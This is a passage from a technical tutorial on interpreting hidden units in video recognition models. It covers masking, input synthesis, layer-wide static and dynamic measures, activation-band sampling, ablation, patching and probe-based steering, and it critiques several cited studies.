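The mask lengths don't directly measure events, though. The search balances keeping the mask short against lowering the score, and Mänttäri and colleagues note that it often stopped before the C-LSTM's score had fallen very far. Some of the drop may also come from the blended images that intermediate mask values produce. A random mask of the same length would be a useful control.

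On Something-Something, I3D's scores were on average 0.20 higher after reversing than after freezing, and on KTH they were 0.57 higher. For the C-LSTM, the differences were 0.08 and 0.22. So a good part of I3D's drop in score when a clip freezes seems to come from losing the movement itself rather than its order.

They also counted the separate bright regions in each frame's Grad-CAM map. I3D averaged 1.6 regions on Something-Something and 1.1 on KTH, while the C-LSTM averaged 3.6 and 32.6. On Something-Something, I3D's regions were closer to the centre and often started there before anything moved. These counts can't show whether motion produced the maps. They may also depend on how finely each network divides the picture. The C-LSTM had two layers for KTH instead of three, which could account for some of its 32.6 regions.

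A researcher can use the mask on a hidden unit by replacing $F_c$ with the unit's score divided by its score on the original clip. Without the division, the length penalty would have little effect for a unit that scores 90 and a large effect for one that scores 0.9.

### Building inputs from noise

Feichtenhofer and colleagues studied a two-stream network without using any real clips. The network takes in appearance and motion separately. One stream receives a colour image, and the other receives optical flow, a record of how far and in which direction each pixel has moved.

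For each unit, they started with random noise in both inputs and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the unit's activation. Without limits, this tends to produce unnatural patterns, so they penalised extreme values and abrupt changes. The penalty on changes is

$$\sum \Big[\kappa\big((\nabla_x X)^2 + (\nabla_y X)^2\big) + \chi\,(\nabla_t X)^2\Big],$$

where $X$ is the input, $\kappa$ controls smoothness across the picture and $\chi$ controls smoothness over time. A large $\chi$ favours slow movement. Setting it to zero allows movement of any speed.

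One unit, in the layer where the two streams first meet, produced coloured blobs in the image and round objects moving in straight lines in the optical flow. Feichtenhofer and colleagues linked it to billiards. When they removed the limit on speed, the optical flow changed to an outward burst, like balls scattering after the white ball hits them. The colour image also changed, although its own penalty had not. They took this as evidence that the unit responds to a certain appearance combined with a certain motion.

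A grid of billiards clips couldn't have separated the unit's response to the balls from its response to their movement. The synthesised inputs show both, but not whether the unit requires both. The optimisation raises the activation through either input, so a unit that adds the two and one that needs them together could produce the same pair of pictures. Giving the network the blobs with no motion, then the motion with a blank image, would distinguish the two kinds of unit.

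Other units kept their preferred direction when the speed limit changed. For one unit, the inputs showed blobs moving upwards at every setting, slowly with a large $\chi$ and faster with a small one. All of these inputs excited the unit strongly, which is reasonable evidence that it responds to a range of speeds.

A response to motion can also come from an accident of the dataset. The output for "applying lipstick" responded more strongly to moving eyes. In the training videos, people's eyes seem to move while they put on lipstick and stay still while someone applies eye makeup. The network had learned this difference in movement, which is real but has little to do with lipstick.

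Most current video models take only colour frames, so a researcher can't synthesise the motion separately. The researcher can still synthesise a whole clip to maximise the unit's response, then freeze or reverse it. If the unit responds just as strongly to one frame of that clip repeated throughout, the motion did not add to its response.

### Measuring a whole layer

Even 400 runs per unit takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of units. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) measured every channel in a layer at once by comparing pairs of altered videos.

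The two clips in a static pair contain the same frames in the same artistic style, but shuffled into a different order. The two clips in a dynamic pair show the same video in different styles, with the frame order intact. For each unit, the method averages the activation map to get one score per video, then calculates the correlation between the scores for the first and second members of the pairs. It sorts the units using a threshold of 0.5.

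| Correlation after shuffling | Correlation after restyling | Kind of unit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Static |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Dynamic |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Joint |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Residual |

They found mainly static and joint units in the last layer of most single-stream models trained on Kinetics-400, including I3D and the transformer TimeSformer. FastOnly, which reads 32 closely spaced frames, was the exception and had many dynamic units. SlowOnly, which reads eight widely spaced frames, had no dynamic units when trained on Kinetics-400, but had some when trained on Something-Something v2 or on Diving48, a dataset of competitive dives.

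These labels are useful for choosing candidates, but they don't replace tests on single units. Correlation ignores changes in scale. If four videos score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their shuffled versions score 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though shuffling halved every score. A unit that responds to movement in general could therefore look static, because lively videos stay livelier than quiet ones after shuffling. Also comparing the average scores would catch this.

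The dynamic label has the opposite weakness. Restyling changes colour and texture but leaves outlines mostly intact, so a unit that responds to the shape of a hand can be labelled dynamic. In their extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate shape from motion. Their results suggest this matters. C2D, whose filters each cover only one frame, had about as much dynamic information as I3D. They concluded that I3D doesn't capture complex dynamics well, but another possibility is that much of what the measure counts as dynamic in both networks is shape.

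They also calculated static and dynamic percentages for the whole last layer. The two versions of the study give different figures for Something-Something v2.

| Training data | SlowOnly: static, dynamic | FastOnly: static, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 38.4%, 21.4% | 30.9%, 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0%, 23.1% | 27.3%, 23.8% |
| Something-Something v2, first version | 30.7%, 28.2% | 21.9%, 31.6% |
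| Something-Something v2, extended version | 32.6%, 23.6% | 23.0%, 28.5% |

It would be easy to read 21.4% as the share of channels that respond to motion. The calculation actually compares three correlations, one for static pairs, one for dynamic pairs and one for identical videos, and converts them into shares that add up to 100%:

$$\text{share}_F = \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}}+e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}}+e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}.$$

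The printed formula for $S_F$ sums the units' correlations, but the papers give $S_{\text{identical}}$ as 1, so the calculation presumably used an average. On that reading, the figures for SlowOnly on Kinetics-400 correspond to an average correlation of about 0.95 after shuffling and 0.37 after restyling. Shuffling the frames hardly affected how its units ranked the videos. For FastOnly on Something-Something v2, the first version's figures give about 0.25 after shuffling and 0.61 after restyling.

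The Diving48 result is surprising because the dataset's makers designed it to require long-term motion, with dives that may differ by a single flip or rotation. To check the result, Kowal and colleagues trained and tested models on shuffled frames. Accuracy fell much further on Something-Something v2 than on Diving48 or Kinetics-400. Shuffling keeps every body position in the clip, so perhaps the set of positions is often enough to identify a dive. A grid of clips that all show the same dive is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the unit responds to motion.

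Measures of this kind also test only the properties that someone chose in advance. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) instead grouped regions of video by the similarity of their internal activations, then looked at what the regions in each group had in common. In a model that tracks hidden objects, they found groups that appeared to correspond to containers and to collisions. Labelling a collision "dynamic" would be correct but very incomplete. These groups are also patterns across many channels, so a search through single units might miss them.

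## From top clips to the unit's whole range and its effect on the model

Nine clips out of 300,000 are 0.003% of the corpus. Even if a unit passes every motion test on those nine, it may respond to something else in the rest of the corpus, and the model's answer may not depend on the unit.

### Sampling by activation band

To see how a unit responds to clips below the top, a researcher can divide its range of scores into bands, such as fifths of the maximum, and draw random clips from each. A rater who can't see the scores then marks the clips that fit the description. Bands of equal width work better than bands with equal numbers of clips, because most units score near zero on most clips. With equal numbers, four of five bands could contain only clips that hardly activate the unit.

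Suppose a researcher says a unit detects a hand pushing a cup, and a complete count of the corpus would give these figures.

| Unit score, as a share of the maximum | Clips | Share that show the push | Clips that show the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 60–80% | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| 40–60% | 1,500 | 20% | 300 |
| 20–40% | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| 0–20% | 290,000 | 1% | 2,900 |

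Precision is the share of high-scoring clips that show the property, and recall is the share of clips with the property that score high. All of the top nine clips show the push, so precision among them is 100%. If "high" means above 60% of the maximum, 400 of the 500 high-scoring clips show the push, so precision is 80%. But only 400 of the 4,000 clips with a push score that high, so recall is 10%.

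The 3,600 pushes that score low are the most useful clips for correcting the description. If the hand fills the picture in most of the high-scoring pushes but is small in the low-scoring ones, the unit may respond only when the hand is large. If the 100 high-scoring clips without a cup push show hands pushing bowls, "cup" was too narrow.

Recall is hard to estimate from bands because the lowest band is so large. A sample of 20 clips from that band would contain no pushes 82% of the time, and the researcher would then estimate recall at about 36%, assuming the other bands were counted correctly. A single push in the sample would lower the estimate to 2.6%. It is easier to sample from clips that show the push. Something-Something's action labels can help the researcher find 100 such clips at random, and the share that score above the threshold estimates recall to within about 3 percentage points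 (one standard error).

### Rating a description on every input

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticised earlier human studies for checking descriptions only against the highest-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, so they call what those studies measured "recall", but it is precision under the definitions above.

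Their alternative is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described property, over all images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the image shows the property and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. If the neuron is either on or off and both the property and the activations are rare, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. For the cup unit, that is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.1}$, or 0.28, even though its top nine all show the property.

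Paying three people to label every image in the ImageNet validation set for one description would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost by choosing images that affect the correlation most. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images show the property, and sampled an image more often when that estimate and the activation were both far from average. To avoid bias, they weighted each image to compensate for its chance of selection. Their method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for similar accuracy.

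The other problem is that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 images show a property, one rater per image would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with a prior probability. If the prior is 1% and two raters both say yes, the probability that the property is present rises only to 31%. With a 50% prior from SigLIP, it rises to 98%. Testing each description with 90 images and two raters cost $0.72.

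Oikarinen and colleagues tested five description methods on 100 neurons in each of two image models. Linear Explanations, which fits descriptions to the whole activation range, had the highest average correlation, at 0.195. CLIP-Dissect, which matches activations with CLIP's similarity scores between images and words, averaged 0.160. The other three, including two that use large language models to write descriptions, averaged 0.120 to 0.125. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model methods did poorly partly because they focus on the top images and produce descriptions that are too specific.

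The ranking may partly reflect the use of SigLIP, which was also used to write the winning descriptions. With the same 1% prior for every image instead of SigLIP's guesses, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over the next method fell to 0.021 on one model and 0.028 on the other. The standard errors were 0.011 to 0.018. Even the best score was low, a correlation of about 0.2. Some of that comes from rater error and from comparing a yes-or-no property with a graded activation, but most of a neuron's behaviour is still unexplained.

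An image model like SigLIP would be bad at identifying which video clips show rightward movement. The researcher can instead sample clips with probability roughly proportional to the square of their standardised activation. In the image study, this worked much better than uniform sampling, but less well than SigLIP-guided sampling.

### The same unit in different corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron in the language model BERT whose meaning seemed to change with the corpus. They ranked whole sentences by the activation of this neuron, number 221 in the last layer. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described events, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

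Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top-activating or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. Comparing the neurons only with random sentences would therefore have suggested that most neurons were meaningful, even though the random directions showed patterns about as often.

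According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, this happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The corpora also occupy different regions of the activation space, so each one can supply a different coherent set. The study covers only one language model, but video models also give similar clips similar activations, so clip grids could have the same problem.

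Raw scores can help explain a disagreement between corpora. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten sentences from pairs of corpora, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. If a video unit's highest activation is 9 on Kinetics but only 4 on Something-Something v2, the Something-Something grid shows clips from the middle of the unit's range. Ranking clips from both corpora together would reveal this.

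The bands provide another check. If a unit responds to pushing, the share of clips with pushes should rise from band to band in both corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on the frequency of individual words. In any one corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron's range for 23% to 30% of the word and neuron pairs they tested. Only 7.4% of pairs showed this in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

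### Units with several triggers

Some disagreements between corpora may come from polysemantic units. If a unit responds to phones and rulers, and 60% of its high-scoring clips show phones, the description "phone" has 60% precision, while "phone or ruler" could reach 100%. A single description that merges the two groups, such as "flat rectangular objects", may be worse than either name.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, separate the groups before naming them. Their method, for image models, has five steps.

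1. Keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is much higher than their median, since these have a clear preference for some images.
2. Take the 20 images that activate the neuron most, and crop each to the region of strongest activation.
3. Group the crops by visual similarity.
4. Use CLIP to choose two names for each group from a fixed vocabulary.
5. Generate new images from each name and measure how often they strongly activate the neuron.

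For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated images of small round beards activated the neuron 26% of the time, compared with 98% for generated images of curly dense coats. The top images alone couldn't have shown which name was wrong.

In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, images generated from the names the method gave to neurons activated those neurons 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect using the same vocabulary. The comparison probably favours the new method because that method uses this activation rate to reject bad names, while CLIP-Dissect has no such step. The test also measures something close to recall, since it checks whether the named property activates the neuron but not whether other properties do too. A generated image can also contain more than its prompt mentions.

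The first two steps need changes for video units. A sparse autoencoder feature that fires on 0.5% of clips has a 99th percentile of zero, so the filter would discard it. Crops should include enough surrounding frames and image area to show movement. Clips with a trigger that produces only medium activation may never reach the top 20, so it helps to group clips from the middle bands as well.

The grouping step can also split a unit that has only one trigger. Ji and colleagues choose the number of groups with the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score is undefined for a single group, so this method always gives at least two. Blind raters can check whether the groups are distinguishable.

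### Changing the unit's output

An accurate description of what activates a unit doesn't show how the model uses the unit's output. To find out, the researcher changes that output while the model runs and measures the effect on a later output, such as a class score.

Ablation replaces the unit's output with a fixed value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can mislead. If a unit outputs about 5 for every clip, it carries almost no information about the clip, but later layers may depend on that 5, so setting it to zero could do a lot of damage. Replacing the output with its average over the corpus removes the differences between clips and keeps the constant part.

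Amplification multiplies the unit's output or adds to it. If a unit supports the class "pushing something from left to right", raising its output should raise that class's score. Very large values may produce activations far outside those that occurred in training, so it is best to stay within the range the unit reaches on real clips.

Patching copies the unit's activation map from one clip's run into another's. Suppose the class score is 8 for a clip of a rightward push and 2 for the same clip in reverse. If copying the unit's map from the first run into the second raises the score from 2 to 3.5, the recovery is

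$$\frac{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{receiving clip}}}{S_{\text{source clip}}-S_{\text{receiving clip}}} = \frac{3.5-2}{8-2} = 25\%.$$

The two clips should differ as little as possible apart from the property under test. If they show different kitchens, the patch may also carry information about the kitchen.

Changing almost any active unit has some effect, so each of these tests needs a control. The researcher can repeat the test on 19 random units from the same layer with similar average outputs and similar variation between clips. If the chosen unit is no different from the others, it will have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. Dokme and Vishwanath included a random comparison of this kind when they removed ten features. The effect should also be larger on clips that show the property than on clips that don't. If removing a "pushing" unit lowers every class score equally,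 the model probably uses the unit for more than pushing.

### Where to measure the effect

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) shows how the choice of measurement can determine the result in advance. Alam trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the fifth-layer activations of VideoMAE to separate physically possible videos from impossible ones, then added multiples of the unit vector $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$ to the activations, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. A large enough positive multiple made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and a large enough negative multiple made it classify every one as possible.

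But at the fifth layer, this follows from the arithmetic. If $h$ is the average activation and $\alpha$ is the amount added, the probe's score becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v)+b = w\cdot h+b+\alpha\lVert w\rVert.$$

Raising $\alpha$ therefore always raises the probe's score. Alam also found no effect from adding the vector at layers 6 to 11, and concluded that the physics representation is in earlier layers. But the study measured every result with the probe at layer 5, which changes to later layers can't affect. Adding the vector at earlier layers can affect the probe's score, and it did, but this shows only that the change reached layer 5, not that the model used it for anything.

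The same mistake is easy to make with a unit, because amplifying a unit always raises a score that includes it with positive weight. A measurement further downstream, such as a trained classifier's class score or the model's prediction of hidden frames, gives much better evidence that the model uses the unit.

### When removing a unit changes nothing

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a unit's effect when another unit gives the same output. If units A and B respond identically to a push, and the next layer takes the larger value, ablating either one alone leaves that value unchanged. The two ablations would suggest that the model uses neither unit, although it needs at least one of them.

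Removing one attention head from a video transformer often changes little, so Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, removed a random quarter of a model's 384 heads at a time. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and repeated this 3,000 times for each of two tasks. They measured a head's importance as the average fall in accuracy over the trials in which it was removed.

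In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of attention heads with the highest individual importance scores lowered accuracy on ten Something-Something actions by 34.3 percentage points, while removing the lowest-scoring quarter raised it by 3.9 points. Removing the quarter that attended over the shortest distances in the picture lowered accuracy even more, by 43.6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this larger drop to local heads working together, with each layer passing information a little further across the clip.

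Random trials can miss this kind of joint effect. If five heads can replace each other, a trial that removes a random quarter of the heads removes all five only about 0.1% of the time, or about three times in 3,000 trials. The other trials leave at least one of the five in place, so all five look less important than they are as a group. The same would happen with five similar units.

Yang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier after each ablation. Their results therefore show whether information about the action was still available, not how much an existing classifier relied on the ablated heads. A head also produces many values at once, so a large effect from ablating one head is weak evidence about any single unit.

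If ablating one unit has no effect, the next step is to ablate it together with the units whose scores rise and fall with it over the corpus. The control is to ablate an equal number of random units. If ablating the correlated group has no effect either, it is more plausible that the model doesn't use the information for this task, though it may still use it for another.

### A strike and a gutter ball

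*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) studies information that seems to have little effect on a model's answer. Chereddy gave a ViViT model trained on Kinetics-400 two bowling videos, one ending in a strike and the other in a gutter ball. The model classified both as bowling, with scores of 17.0 and 16.5. The difference between the model's activations for the two videos grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 in the last layer.

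Chereddy then copied the output of one block at a time from the strike run into the gutter run. Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Copying the output of a single attention block in layers 4 to 10 recovered 38% to 54% of the final difference, and copying that of a single MLP recovered 42% to 60%. The MLP had the larger effect in every layer from 4 to 9, but not in layer 10. Chereddy concludes from this that attention gathers evidence and the MLPs combine it into a representation of the outcome.

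These percentages are probably too high. The study divides the length of the change produced by the patch by the length of the original difference, and uses the direction of the change only to choose a plus or minus sign. Suppose the original difference is (100, 0) and the patch produces a change of (5, 50). The change is about 50 long and points slightly toward the strike run, so this measure gives a recovery of about 50%. Projecting the change onto the original difference gives 5%, which is how much of the distance from the gutter run to the strike run the patch actually covers.

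The two videos may also differ in ways other than the outcome. A probe could tell them apart perfectly from the first layer, which Chereddy attributes to superficial differences, and he acknowledges that background texture could have contributed to the main result. Patching from a second gutter-ball video would help check this. If it changed the activations as much as patching from the strike video did, much of the effect would be unrelated to the strike.

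Chereddy also zeroed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the bowling score. The score fell by only 0.34 for the strike and 0.02 for the gutter ball. Chereddy takes this as evidence that the model represents the outcome separately from the class. The small drops could also mean that the other 90% of tokens contain plenty of evidence of bowling, such as the lane. The study reports no ablation of random tokens for comparison.

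Despite these weaknesses, the example is useful for studying a hidden unit. A unit could respond strongly to strikes, and every clip in its grid could show one, yet removing the unit could leave the "bowling" score almost unchanged. Testing only the class score would miss anything else the model might use the unit for, such as captions. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so patching a whole block doesn't show which of them carry information about the outcome.

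### Variables spread over many units

Sometimes a unit really does respond to a property, but the model represents that property with so many units that no single one matters much. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found this for motion direction in V-JEPA 2. Its researchers described each neuron's response to a ball moving in direction $\theta$ as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta,$$

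which rises and falls smoothly around a preferred direction. Take a unit with the response $1+\cos\theta$, where 0° is rightward. Its top clips all show rightward movement, but it also reaches half its maximum for movement straight up or straight down. If its output is 1.5, the ball could be moving 60° above rightward or 60° below it. Other units are needed to tell which.

Removing one unit from such a group has very little effect. Suppose 360 units have preferred directions one degree apart, and a later layer estimates motion direction by adding up those directions, each weighted by its unit's response. For a ball moving right, removing the unit that prefers 45° shifts the estimate by only about 0.4°. An ablation would probably look like a null result, even though the unit detects direction and the model in this example uses it.

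*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* tests how widely the model spreads information about direction across a layer's dimensions. The researchers trained a probe to read direction, removed the dimensions it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until probes no longer worked. They then changed the activations so that the probes would all read the same target direction, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on different videos. That probe's reading was on average 83° from the target before the change. Changing the dimensions used by one to five probes left an error of more than 50°. Changing those used by 20 probes, which made up 40 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, reduced the error to 12°. The paper contrasts this with language models, where changing far fewer dimensions can be enough.

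Using a separate probe makes this a better test than reusing the original probes. It still measures only what a probe can read at the same layer, not what the model does next, and the videos show a single computer-generated ball. A different intervention in the same study gives some evidence about later processing. Blocking attention between nearby tokens in the layers where direction first becomes readable lowered the direction probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains, from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%, so the damage was fairly specific to information that depends on time.

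The number of dimensions depends on the method as well as the model. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* needed about 20 probes before it could no longer separate possible from impossible events, while Alam needed only two or three in a smaller VideoMAE. Alam's first probe was only 70% accurate, so it started much closer to chance.

A single unit is probably the wrong thing to study if a probe on the whole layer separates the clips far better than the unit does. For example, the unit's score might separate rightward from leftward clips 68% of the time, while a probe on all the units reaches 97% on new clips. The researcher can then study the probe's direction instead of the unit. If $h$ is a token's activation vector and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the score is $h\cdot v$, and ablation replaces $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)v$. Clip grids, bands and controls work as before,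 except that the controls use random directions instead of random units.

A researcher who has no property in mind to train a probe on can get directions from the groups of similar video regions found by Kowal, Dave and colleagues' concept discovery. Yang and colleagues summarise that work as finding mostly groups for positions in space and time in early layers, and groups for objects and events in deeper layers. Subtracting the layer's overall average activation from a group's average gives a direction to test in the same way. The direction's top clips will tend to look alike because the grouping put similar activations together, so testing it on new clips and removing it to see what changes in the model give stronger evidence.
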